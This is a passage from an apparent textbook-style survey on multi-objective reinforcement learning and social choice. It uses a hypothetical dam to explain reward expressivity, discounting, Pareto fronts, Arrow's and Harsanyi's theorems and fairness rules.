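Two features of the theorem limit its practical implications. It takes the objectives' rewards as given, so the modeller can still put a bent yearly curve inside the reward for fish. It also requires a correct ranking of all policies, when the town needs only the best one. Skalse and Abate concede that if the desired policy always takes the same action in a given state, some reward makes it optimal. For example, the modeller could give a point for every action that agrees with the policy, but would have to know the policy before writing the reward. They also argue that in complex problems a program rarely finds the exact optimum,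 so the reward has to rank the other policies it might find.

Even the weaker standard fails for some goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that the only optimal policy for a goal with a constraint may be a randomised one, as with the lottery between A and C in the previous section. A single reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

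Skalse and Abate prove a related result about caution towards gambles, which economists represent by making utility a curved function of the total reward. Changing the monthly rewards can't reproduce that curve if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and any sequence of states and actions counts as possible, because two rewards that rank all histories alike then have totals that differ only by a scale factor and a constant. In a particular river many sequences can't occur, which sometimes allows an exception, but the resulting reward may fail when the model of the river changes.

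They find another limit for goals about what *could* happen, such as "always keep enough water to be able to refill the lake by June". If the transition function is known, the modeller can work out which states allow this and penalise the others. A revised rainfall forecast would change which states qualify, so the modeller would have to rewrite the reward.

### Keeping a record of past rewards

Most planning and learning algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which for a single reward is

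best value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of [reward + γ × average best value of the next state]

The equation lets a program ignore the past, because rewards already earned add the same amount to every option. This fails when a curved utility applies to the total, because u(past + future) generally doesn't equal u(past) + u(future). For example, suppose a river has earned (1, 0) so far, and one decision remains, between (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). A program that ignores the past gives these options utilities of 0 and 0.6 and picks the second, for a final total of (1.6, 0.6) and a utility of 0.6. The first option would have given a total of (1, 1) and a utility of 1.

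The usual fix is to use an *augmented state*, which adds the running total for each objective to the description of the lake and the river. If later rewards are discounted, the state must also include the date. The change in utility at each step then depends only on the augmented state and what happens next, so it is a Markov reward, and the Bellman equation applies again. However, the model becomes much larger, since recording three totals at 100 levels each turns every original state into a million states.

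Vamplew and Foale (2026) give an example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. A program first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, then chooses which objective gets another 4 points. If the utility u is the smaller of the two totals, a program that stores the first award always ends with (4, 4) and a utility of 4. A program that uses only the current state chooses wrongly half the time and averages a utility of 2.

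Their main point, which earlier work had overlooked, is that a policy that uses running totals must keep receiving rewards for as long as it operates. A policy trained on an ordinary single reward can run without it after training, because its choices depend only on the state. Supplying rewards is easy in a video game, but a robot may have learned in a laboratory with motion sensors and thermal cameras that its owner's kitchen lacks. At the dam, the operators would need up-to-date figures for fish and farm income before choosing each month's release. Fish surveys are expensive and farm accounts arrive late, so the policy could be working from last year's totals.

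Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards when nobody can observe them. The result depends on when the predictions replace the real rewards. They add a safe route to the example that always ends with (3, 3). If the program can see the first award, the risky route is better because it guarantees a utility of 4. But a predictive model learns only that the first award averages (2, 2). A program that trained on real awards and then received predictions would still take the risky route, but it would have to guess at the second step and would average a utility of 2. A program trained on the predictions from the start could learn to take the safe route and get 3. Before it trains a policy, an agency should therefore decide what it will measure once the policy is in use.

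### The dispute over a single number

These limits bear on the argument of *Reward is enough* (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They imagined an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. They held that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They saw methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases that don't usually generalise.

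In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They point out that no weighted sum selects some trade-offs, such as policy B under straight value curves. Like Hayes and colleagues, they also note that a single-reward program is hard to adapt when priorities change. They argue that animals trade off hunger, thirst and many other drives at rates that change with circumstances. They also find the pebble collector alarming, because nothing in its reward discourages it from harming whatever is in the way of collecting more pebbles.

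The argument from animals is the least persuasive of these for someone designing a reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* observes that a shifting exchange rate between drives can be represented in the state, so having several drives doesn't by itself rule out a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that evolution selects for reproduction alone and still produced animals with many drives. A single signal may well be enough to produce capable behaviour.

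A town, though, needs a reward that somebody can write down, question and revise. Vamplew and colleagues point out that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't tell anyone how to build a reward that would produce a squirrel's behaviour. The two sides can largely be reconciled on the mathematics. If the state includes the running totals, a single reward can represent any goal that ranks policies by the average utility of those totals, including a risk-averse one, but without the totals it generally can't.

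Richer ways of stating goals don't solve everything either. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms, from ordinary rewards to formulas in temporal logic, which can state that something must always or eventually happen. They concluded that none is both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. It is better for a modeller to start from what the town wants and look for the simplest formalism that can express it.

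### What the discount factor does to slow growth

All these calculations take the discount factor as given, but for slow processes it can matter more than the weights. Suppose planting a hectare of slow-growing trees costs $1,000 and yields $20,000 of timber after 80 years.

| Yearly discount factor γ | Value today of the timber | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $330 | Don't plant |
| 0.97 | $1,750 | Plant |
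| 0.99 | $8,950 | Plant |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the same timber 27 times as valuable. Few people would guess that the effect is so large if asked about γ directly, so an analyst should show them a table like this one before choosing γ.

The discount factor also affects when to cut an existing forest. If its timber gains 3 per cent in value each year and γ is 0.95, $1 of timber left standing for a year is worth $1.03 × 0.95 ≈ $0.98 today, so the model recommends felling everything now. At γ = 0.98 the figure is $1.01, and the model recommends waiting. These calculations count only timber. If people also value the standing forest each year at 3 per cent of its timber's value, waiting is worth $1.01 even at γ = 0.95.

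### Objectives with different discount factors

People may want to discount some things faster than others. A farmer with debts needs income this year but may care almost as much about salmon in 2060 as about salmon now. Giving each objective its own discount factor can represent this difference, but it can also produce plans that nobody carries out.

Pitis (2023) shows how in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, with a person who either works or plays each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

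| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, so playing for one more day looks best again. The person therefore plays every day and gets the worst result in the table. A dam manager who discounts farm income quickly and fish slowly could postpone restoring the river in the same way, planning each year to start the next.

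Pitis proves that the problem is general. Three reasonable requirements are that the combined preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the plan made today for tomorrow match the choice made tomorrow, and that two options rank equally whenever they are equal on every objective. Together with two technical conditions, these requirements force all the discount factors to be equal. If the discount factors differ, a reward that depends only on the original state can't meet the requirements.

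The fix is again to store more information, here one extra number per objective. After each step, the model multiplies an objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides the result by the combined discount factor. With a combined factor of 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 0.56 after a day. Playing on the second day is then worth 0.28 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.98, less than the 3.00 from working, so the person keeps to the plan.

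A plan that nobody abandons has its own drawback, because it binds later generations to the first generation's weights. Pitis proposes letting the old weights fade gradually. In one example, the person's tastes shift over the first ten days towards playing only occasionally. Ignoring earlier weights gives the first day's planner a value of 2.635, out of a possible 3.200. Carrying over 95 per cent of the accumulated weighting at each step gives 3.163, and the plan still eventually follows the new tastes.

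When the discount factors are constant, the extra numbers depend only on how long the plan has been running, so an agency could publish them as a schedule. With the factors in Pitis's example, farm income would count in full relative to fish in the first year, at 56 per cent in the second and 31 per cent in the third. Farmers who saw that schedule would probably object, and the agency would learn that a factor of 0.5 was not what they meant.

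## Computing the possible trade-offs and letting people choose

Most of the methods so far find out what people want before the model looks for a policy. An agency can also have the model compute a set of good policies first, then show people what each one achieves and let them pick one without stating any weights. If people construct their preferences while answering questions, this order at least lets them do so while looking at real possibilities. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of tools for this kind of choice, gives this as a reason to ask for preferences during or after the computation.

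### Which policies to compute

For the dam, the *Pareto front* (the policies that no other available policy dominates) consists of A, B and C. The *convex coverage set* can be smaller, because it only has to include a best policy for every possible set of weights in a weighted sum. The scaled scores show why it doesn't need B.

| Policy | Adult fish | Farm income | Lake access |
|---|---|---|---|
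| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Even mix of A and C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

As before, B is not optimal under any weighted sum, because the mix beats it on all three objectives, so the convex coverage set contains only A and C. If an engineer drew 30 sets of weights at random, C would be optimal for about 17 of them and A for about 13.

The smaller set is enough if the manager may choose a policy at random. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that, for any other policy, some mixture of policies from the convex coverage set does at least as well on every objective. But these results are averages, and a single river gets either A or C. For the resident with the bent curve, a single coin toss between A and C has an average utility of 0.525, compared with 0.68 for B.

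Mixing policies A and C suits a ministry that cares about the average over many similar rivers, because it can run half of them under A and half under C. Alternating the two policies on one river would not have the same effect, because fish lost in a C year would still be missing in the next A year. Hayes and colleagues reject randomised policies where one bad result is intolerable, for example where the policy might open the dam gates and empty the reservoir. They also expect patients to object if a doctor picks their medicine at random.

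### From preferences to an algorithm

Computing the whole Pareto front can take a long time and produce many policies that nobody wants. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend five steps. The modeller collects whatever people already know about their preferences, decides what kinds of policy are acceptable, works out which set of policies to compute, chooses an algorithm to compute it, and designs a way for people to choose one of the policies. The next table covers the third step.

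| What the modeller knows about preferences | May policies use chance? | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum with known weights | Makes no difference | One policy |
| A weighted sum with unknown weights | Makes no difference | The convex coverage set |
| Only that more of each objective is better | Yes | The convex coverage set, for mixing |
| Only that more of each objective is better | No | The Pareto front, including policies that depend on past rewards |

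A company that sells several goods at market prices is in the second row if it doesn't know next year's prices. The town with the dam is in the last row.

Hayes and colleagues work through an example of that last row, a simulated dam that has to meet demand for water downstream without flooding the land upstream. Their algorithm is *multi-objective natural evolution strategies* (MONES). Each policy is a small neural network that turns the water level into a release. MONES keeps a bell curve for each number inside the network and repeats four steps:

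1. Draw 50 policies from the bell curves and run each one through the simulation ten times.
2. Give a rank of 0 to the policies that no other dominates. Set them aside, give −1 to those that are now undominated, and continue until every policy has a rank. (In the invented dam, A, B and C would get 0, and D, which B dominates, would get −1.)
3. Add a bonus that is close to 0 for policies with near neighbours and close to 1 for those at the edges of the range.
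4. Shift the centres and widths of the bell curves in the direction that raises these scores.

After 30 rounds, 48 of the 50 policies were reasonably close to the best trade-offs found, and 11 were undominated. For comparison, the researchers ran a single-objective version of the algorithm 30 times, with new random weights each time. Most of those runs ended at almost the same balance between flooding and unmet demand, and the 30 runs together needed far more simulation than MONES. The example has only one lake and two objectives, so it doesn't show how well MONES would work on a harder problem.

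Before showing the policies to anyone, the modeller should run each one again in fresh simulations. Hayes and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm's own estimates can be noisy or biased. People relying on these estimates may reject the policy they would have liked best, or choose one that turns out worse than estimated. The second error is likely when there are hundreds of candidates, because the most attractive estimates tend to be those inflated by chance. Showing the bad years as well as the averages also helps, since two policies with the same average number of fish can carry very different risks of collapse.

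### Naming a target instead of weights

With more than three objectives, the whole front becomes hard to compute and to display. Dujardin and Chadès (2016), in *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, recommend searching only near what a person wants. In the *reference point method*, the person names a target for each objective, a program finds the policy that comes closest, and the person revises the target until the result is satisfactory. For each objective, the program calculates

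gap = (result − target) ÷ (best possible result − worst possible result)

and then chooses the policy that maximises

smallest gap + ρ × (sum of all the gaps)

The number ρ is positive but tiny. It breaks ties in favour of policies that do better on the other objectives, so the program never returns a dominated policy.

Suppose a resident asks for 60 thousand fish, $8 million of farm income and 80 days on the lake, and the program uses the ranges from the first section.

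| Policy | Fish gap | Income gap | Lake gap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

None of the policies meets the whole target, and the program returns B, which no weighted sum would have selected. If the resident then asks for 80 thousand fish and accepts $4 million, the program returns A.

Dujardin and Chadès tested the method on two conservation problems. One concerned sea otters and northern abalone, two endangered species off the Pacific coast of Canada. Otters eat abalone, so helping one species can harm the other. Each year for 20 years, managers could introduce otters, police abalone poaching, control the otters, or split their effort between policing and otter control. Twenty evenly spaced pairs of weights produced only four distinct results, none balanced between the species, while twenty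 evenly spaced targets produced 19, including several balanced ones.

This success partly depends on randomising actions. The program sets how often to take each action in each state, and achieving a result between those of two non-random policies generally requires the manager to randomise. An agency unwilling to decide at random whether to control otters would have fewer compromises available.

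The other problem was to choose 120 of 3,600 squares of land to manage within a budget. The five objectives were slowing the flow of water, storing carbon and helping three species. Dujardin and Chadès generated 10,000 random plans, kept 300 that none of the others dominated, and used each as a target. The method's plans were on average at least 28 per cent better on every objective, and computing all 300 took 84 seconds. Random plans are easy to beat, and the map was invented, but the speed matters because people have to wait for an answer each time they change the target.

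The method's ranges still act as weights. With the ranges used here, falling short by 10 thousand fish counts the same as falling short by $2 million or 20 days. If the target is 70 thousand fish, $7 million and 80 days, the program returns A, but doubling the range for fish changes the answer to B. The resident can correct this by moving the target, but only if they notice that the result isn't what they wanted.

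### Forest carbon and frozen ground

People can choose only from the policies the algorithm finds. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated northern forest in which most of the algorithms tested did badly. Northern forests hold an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the carbon stored on land, much of it in permafrost. Planted trees absorb carbon but also change how much heat reaches the frozen soil. Dense conifers store carbon well, but their dark crowns absorb summer sunlight. They also catch snow that would otherwise insulate the ground, so more of the winter cold reaches the soil. Deciduous trees let deep snow build up but reflect more sunlight when bare.

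Each year for 50 years, the program picks one of five changes in the number of trees and one of five shares of conifers. It receives one reward for carbon and one for permafrost. The permafrost reward is

(heat leaving the deep soil − 2.5 × heat entering it) ÷ 40

cut off at −1 and 1. Dsouza and colleagues chose the factor of 2.5 because permafrost often can't recover once it has thawed. This is a value judgment inside one of the objectives, and people who see only the final trade-offs would not know about it.

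Programs trained on the carbon reward alone learned quickly, but those trained on the permafrost reward alone barely improved, whether they managed one site or many. More trees raise the carbon reward almost immediately, while their effect on the deep soil is slow and hard to separate from the weather.

In the main test, a single program had to manage varied sites under any weighting of carbon and permafrost. The researchers compared three learning methods with simple fixed rules. Two of the learning methods used PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The third used EUPG, which lets the policy take into account the rewards received so far.

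| Method | Average weighted reward | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum PPO, which skips some sites during training | 8.5 | 84.3 |
| PPO Gated, which handles planting and thinning separately | 4.7 | 23.6 |
| EUPG with varying weights | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| Fixed rule: aim for 1,000 trees per hectare | 4.3 | 20.6 |
| Fixed rule: restore a forest of conifers only | 4.1 | 21.4 |

PPO Gated barely outperformed the fixed rules, and EUPG did worse than both. According to Dsouza and colleagues, PPO Gated planted dense conifers because the steady carbon signal overwhelmed the permafrost signal. EUPG received conflicting training signals as the weights changed, so it changed the forest very little. With both methods, giving an objective more weight sometimes produced less of it. Curriculum PPO avoided sites where training went badly and learned to keep a moderate density of mixed species.

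A government that saw only the weaker methods' results might conclude that no sacrifice of carbon could protect the permafrost, when the program had not learned how to protect it. Modellers can reduce this risk by comparing several algorithms and including simple rules among the candidates. Dsouza and colleagues present the simulator as a research tool. It would need calibration against field data before anyone used it to manage a forest.

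### Trade-offs on the Nile and the Volta

For the Nile model described in the first section, Osika and colleagues compared three general learning algorithms with a method that water engineers developed, *evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search*. This method writes the release rule as a formula with adjustable numbers, then repeatedly varies and recombines the best versions. It found 327 policies. GPI-LS, the best of the learning algorithms, found 41 and reached 68 per cent of the hypervolume of the engineers' method. The other two reached 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

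The engineers' method may have used more simulated decisions than the learning algorithms, which each trained for 200,000 monthly decisions. It made 20,000 evaluations, or 4.8 million decisions if each evaluation covered the full 240 months. Hypervolume is also only a rough guide to how useful a set of policies is. In one round of the MONES example, the expected utility for users with random weights almost doubled, while the hypervolume rose by only 30 per cent.

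The numbers in the engineers' formula have no physical meaning, a drawback that *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) points out. A dam operator can see what a policy achieves in simulation but can't easily check the rule by reading it.

The same method has produced a result for Ghana that people can debate without discussing weights. The Akosombo and Kpong dams on the Lower Volta supply cheap electricity, but they changed the river, and many people downstream lost their traditional livelihoods. Owusu, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the trade-offs in re-operating dams for the environment*, examined three patterns of release that would help the river's ecosystem. They found that these releases would be possible if the amount of power that Akosombo must guarantee fell by 12 to 38 per cent, depending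 on the pattern. Ghanaians can ask where the replacement power would come from and whether the benefit to the river justifies the change. The figures also depend on the climate. *The practice and opportunities in re-operating dams for the environment* reports that either more or less water flowing into Akosombo would ease the conflict between generating power and helping the river.

### Picking one policy from hundreds

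People can't realistically compare 327 policies one by one. The easiest way to shorten the list is to filter it, for instance by removing every policy with fewer than 40 thousand fish. Starting with loose limits is better, because a strict limit may remove a policy people would have accepted had they seen it. An analyst can also group policies with similar results and show one from each group. But policies with similar results may require very different actions, so people who care about how the river is run should see those differences too.

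Another option is active learning, as in the section on comparisons, except that every question is about policies the person could actually have. Hayes and colleagues describe a version that can fit curved utility functions and assumes only that more of each objective is better.

Visual displays let people explore the trade-offs themselves. A *parallel coordinates plot* has a vertical axis for each objective and draws each policy as a line across them, but the lines are hard to tell apart when there are hundreds of policies. Scatter plots show two objectives at a time, so four objectives need six plots and five need ten. *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) tested both, along with radar charts and heat maps, which show scores as colours. People decided faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in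 accuracy. Participants also seemed to consider only a limited number of objectives. Those who often used charts did better, so training may help.

In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues had 142 people make nine decisions about how much waste a factory could discharge into a lake. The decisions involved up to three objectives: income, water quality and a low risk of sudden ecological collapse. Some participants could move sliders and watch the results change, while others saw six sample images. Some saw the real names of the objectives, and others saw only letters. Both differences affected how well people used the diagrams. Participants earned between $7 and $17 depending on how close they came to the Pareto front, and the average payment was $16, so most probably came close. This shows that when there are few objectives,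 people can avoid choices that could be improved on one objective without losing on another. It does not show that they pick the trade-off they would still want after more thought.

There is less evidence from real decisions. Cibulski (2024), in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*, describes PAVED, a display that helps experts form preferences as they learn what is achievable. Experts found it useful for their everyday decisions, and Cibulski recorded adoptions after four years. A town council would have less practice with such tools. Oral (2023) surveyed 88 visual decision tools and found a notable lack of support for working out preferences. Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling (2019), in *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*, wrote that no earlier study had formally asked practitioners what they thought of trade-offs computed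 this way. Osika and colleagues conclude in their survey that researchers still mostly assume what decision-makers need.

### Choosing a policy or stating weights

The main advantage of showing people the policies is that they can see what they would give up for each gain. Moving from B to A, for example, costs the town $150 a year for each extra fish. Showing the policies might also suit people like those at Glen Canyon who refused to state weights but had firm views about the river. Seeing the results can also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a city that treats traffic pollution as one total until a map shows high levels around a school. The city can then add a separate objective for pollution near schools and compute the policies again.

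This approach gets harder as the number of objectives grows. Osika and colleagues note in their survey that trade-offs can be overwhelming with only three or four objectives, and that five can produce hundreds of policies. The Glen Canyon case had 18 metrics. Computing a large set of policies also takes longer than finding the best policy for one agreed utility function, so the extra work may be wasted if people already know their preferences and expect them to last.

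Whoever draws up the shortlist can also influence the choice. The resident with the bent curve prefers B to A and A to C, so an analyst who wants the town to adopt A can simply leave out B. The omission could also be accidental, since software that computes only the convex coverage set never produces B. An agency can protect against this by publishing the full set of policies and the rules it used to shorten the list, and by letting anyone put a policy back. It should also check how each policy treats different groups, because a policy that leaves one group with almost nothing can still be on the Pareto front.

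When there are too many objectives to compare by eye, an agency can compute the policies first and then use swing weighting over the range of results they produce. In the dam example, residents would learn that lake access varies by only 20 days between the policies, while farm income varies by $14 million. They could then base their weights on those differences and compare the few policies that score highest.

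## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

So far, only one resident, an angler, has chosen between the dam's policies. The angler has straight value curves and weights of 0.5 on fish, 0.3 on farm income and 0.2 on lake access. A farmer in the same town gives these attributes weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The angler ranks policy A first and C last, the farmer ranks C first and A last, and the dam can follow only one policy.

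Weighting two people's preferences often involves the same mathematics as weighting one person's objectives, but choosing the weights is a different problem. When the angler gives up farm income for more fish, the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain, and can judge whether the exchange is worth it. If the town adopts A, the farmer loses and the angler gains. Asking either of them more questions will not show how much the farmer's loss should count against the angler's gain, so someone has to decide.

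### How the scale decides the winner

The simplest rule is to add the two people's scores. An analyst can use the original scores, or first rescale each person's so that their least favoured policy gets 0 and their most favoured gets 1.

| Policy | Angler | Farmer | Sum | Angler, rescaled | Farmer, rescaled | Sum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.292 | 0.375 |
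| C | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C wins on the original scores because the farmer's scores vary by 0.24 and the angler's by only 0.12, which gives the farmer twice the influence. After rescaling, A and C tie. If the town instead picks the policy that is best for whoever does worse on the rescaled scores, B wins. Any of the three policies can therefore rank first without either person changing their preferences.

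Using the original scores assumes that going from an empty river, no farm income and a closed lake to the best level of all three matters equally to both people. Using the rescaled scores assumes that going from their own least favourite policy to their favourite matters equally to both. This second assumption would be poor if the farmer would lose the farm under A and the angler would lose only a hobby under C.

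Rescaling also makes the result depend on which policies are on the list. If the analyst adds policy D, which B dominates, the angler's worst score falls to 0.44. C's rescaled score for the angler then rises to 0.2, which breaks the tie in C's favour. An analyst can reduce this problem by rescaling over everything the model could do, instead of over a shortlist.

### When only rankings count

A town could avoid comparing strengths of preference by asking people only for rankings. Suppose three residents rank three policies, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the town adopts, a majority would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

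In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that combines people's rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the five conditions for such a rule in their standard form.

| Condition | What the rule must do | A rule that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Work for every combination of rankings | A majority vote that gives no answer when there is a cycle |
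| Social ordering | Produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, but never a cycle | A majority vote on each pair |
| Weak Pareto | Rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y | Always ranking the existing release schedule first |
| Non-dictatorship | Let nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case | Adopting the mayor's ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Rank x against y using only people's preferences between those two | Giving points for each place in a person's ranking |

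If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

A town can sometimes drop the first condition. If everybody sees B as a compromise and nobody ranks it last, majority votes among an odd number of residents can't produce a cycle. The economist Duncan Black studied cases like this in the 1940s. But a planner can't count on residents having such preferences, and one of the three residents above ranks B last.

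Arrow's rules use only rankings because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In his view, we cannot determine how strongly the angler must prefer A to outweigh the farmer's preference for C.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more hopeful result in 1955 by considering gambles as well as sure outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three conditions:

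1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. The overall ranking satisfies them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

The overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

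The argument resembles the one that limited Markov rewards to weighted sums. If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, they must tie overall by the third condition, so the overall score can depend only on those expected utilities. The overall score and the individual utilities are all averages over the same probabilities, so mixing two gambles mixes them all in the same proportions. The overall score must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus perhaps a constant.

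Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's because the two make different assumptions. Arrow's rule has to work for every possible set of rankings, using only those rankings. Harsanyi's theorem takes one group of people with fixed preferences and uses the sizes of their utilities. Mongin (1994) made the two easier to compare by proving a version of Harsanyi's result for rules that must handle many possible sets of utilities.

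But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all the angler's utilities by ten leaves the angler's choices between gambles unchanged, so those choices can't show how the angler's utilities compare with the farmer's. With equal weights, the town picks C. It picks A if the angler's weight is more than twice the farmer's, and at exactly twice, A and C tie, as they did after rescaling. To choose the weights, the town has to compare utilities between people, which Arrow refused to do.

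No positive weights select B, because the angler and the farmer both prefer a coin toss between A and C. The toss is worth 0.53 to the angler and 0.52 to the farmer, while B is worth 0.48 and 0.47.

### Objections to adding up utilities

Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but not this conclusion. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote him calling the result "primarily a representation theorem". The theorem gives a way to express the overall ranking in numbers, but it does not show that those numbers measure well-being. According to *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005), the criticism rests on the claim that expected-utility theory represents only the order of people's preferences, whereas a utilitarian sum needs utilities whose differences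 are meaningful.

Suppose an angler says that 35 thousand fish is halfway in value between none and 100 thousand, but would accept as little as 25 thousand for certain in place of an even chance of none or 100 thousand. On a scale from 0 for no fish to 1 for 100 thousand, the angler's value curve gives 35 thousand fish a score of 0.5, while the angler's utility function for gambles gives that score to 25 thousand. Adding up utility scores across people therefore treats the angler's caution about risk as if it were a benefit from fish.

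Greaves replies that before decision theory, nobody had fixed exactly which quantity "well-being" referred to, so Harsanyi was free to choose one. On this view, the dispute is mostly about what the word means. That may be right, but an analyst still has to decide which of the angler's two curves to add to the farmer's.

Other critics reject the conditions themselves. The third condition requires the town to prefer a coin toss between A and C to policy B, because both residents do. But the toss will leave one of them with their least favoured policy, so someone who values equality for its own sake might prefer B. Peter Diamond objected to the second condition in 1967. If A and C are equally good overall, the axioms imply that a coin toss between them is no better than either, yet many people would find the toss fairer because it gives both residents a chance.

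Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that people's tastes deserve deference but their beliefs about facts do not. A plan might help the fish and hurt the farms in wet years, and do the reverse in dry years. An angler who expects rain and a farmer who expects drought will both support it, although they can't both be right. A decision model avoids this problem if it applies one set of transition probabilities to everybody's utilities.

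### Rules that favour the worse-off

Summing people's utilities does not account for how evenly the benefits are shared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but *Nash welfare* multiplies utilities, so with two people the even option scores 4 and the other scores 3. *Max-min* ranks options only by the utility of the worst-off person.

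| Rule | Choice on the original scores | Choice on the rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | C | A and C tie |
| Nash welfare | C | B |
| Max-min | B and C tie | B |

Nash welfare only partly solves the scaling problem. Doubling the farmer's scores doubles the product of the two people's scores for every option, so the choice stays the same, but moving the zero point can change it. Both people therefore need to accept what zero means, such as what each would get if the town reached no agreement.

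Max-min can demand a large sacrifice for a tiny gain. On the rescaled scores, choosing B over C gives the angler 0.083 and costs the farmer 0.708. A *generalised Gini* rule is less extreme. It sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the lowest score:

G = w₁ × lowest score + w₂ × second-lowest score + …, where w₁ > w₂ > …

Equal weights make this an average, and putting all the weight on the lowest score makes it max-min. On the rescaled scores, B wins only if the worse-off resident gets more than 89 per cent of the weight.

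Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule to train sets of policies. They show that the convex coverage set always contains a policy that is best under the rule, provided policies can be random. Without randomness, the set for the dam contains only A and C, even though B is best under a Gini rule that puts 90 per cent of the weight on the worse-off resident.

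Siddique and colleagues also show that a policy can be fairer if it considers past rewards, because it can then make up for earlier inequality. They tested three new methods on several problems, including the sea otters and abalone from the previous section. The first applies the Gini rule, the second also keeps a record of past rewards, and the third adds chance as well. All three produced more even densities of the two species and higher Gini scores than three existing algorithms. The third had the highest Gini score. Its hypervolume was 2.91, against 2.82 for the best existing algorithm, so it was fairer without worsening the overall set of trade-offs.

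The methods had an advantage because they were trained on the same rule used to score them. More importantly, the test measures fairness between two species, each standing for one objective. The Gini rule gives the same score when two entries are swapped. That is reasonable when the entries are two people's utilities, but a town has no duty to treat fish and days on the lake alike. Equal densities are also a questionable aim for conservation, since a density that is safe for abalone might be too low for otters.

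### What to pool

An agency can combine people's preferences at several stages, and the choice of stage affects the result. The easiest method is to average their weights. Averaging the angler's and farmer's weights gives 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25. C scores highest with these weights, as it did when their utilities were added. The two methods always give the same result when everyone has the same value curves.

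They can disagree if the curves differ. Suppose the angler uses the bent curve for fish, which gives A 0.63, B 0.68 and C 0.42, while the farmer keeps the straight one. The sums are now 1.03, 1.15 and 1.06, so B ranks first. An analyst who averages the weights and applies straight curves would still recommend C and would ignore the angler's fear of a collapse. Calculating each person's utilities separately and then combining them is therefore safer.

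Combining people's rewards at each step gives the same answer as combining their totals if the rule is a sum and everybody discounts the future at the same rate. Combining rewards at each step doesn't work for rules such as max-min or Gini, which require a running total for each person.

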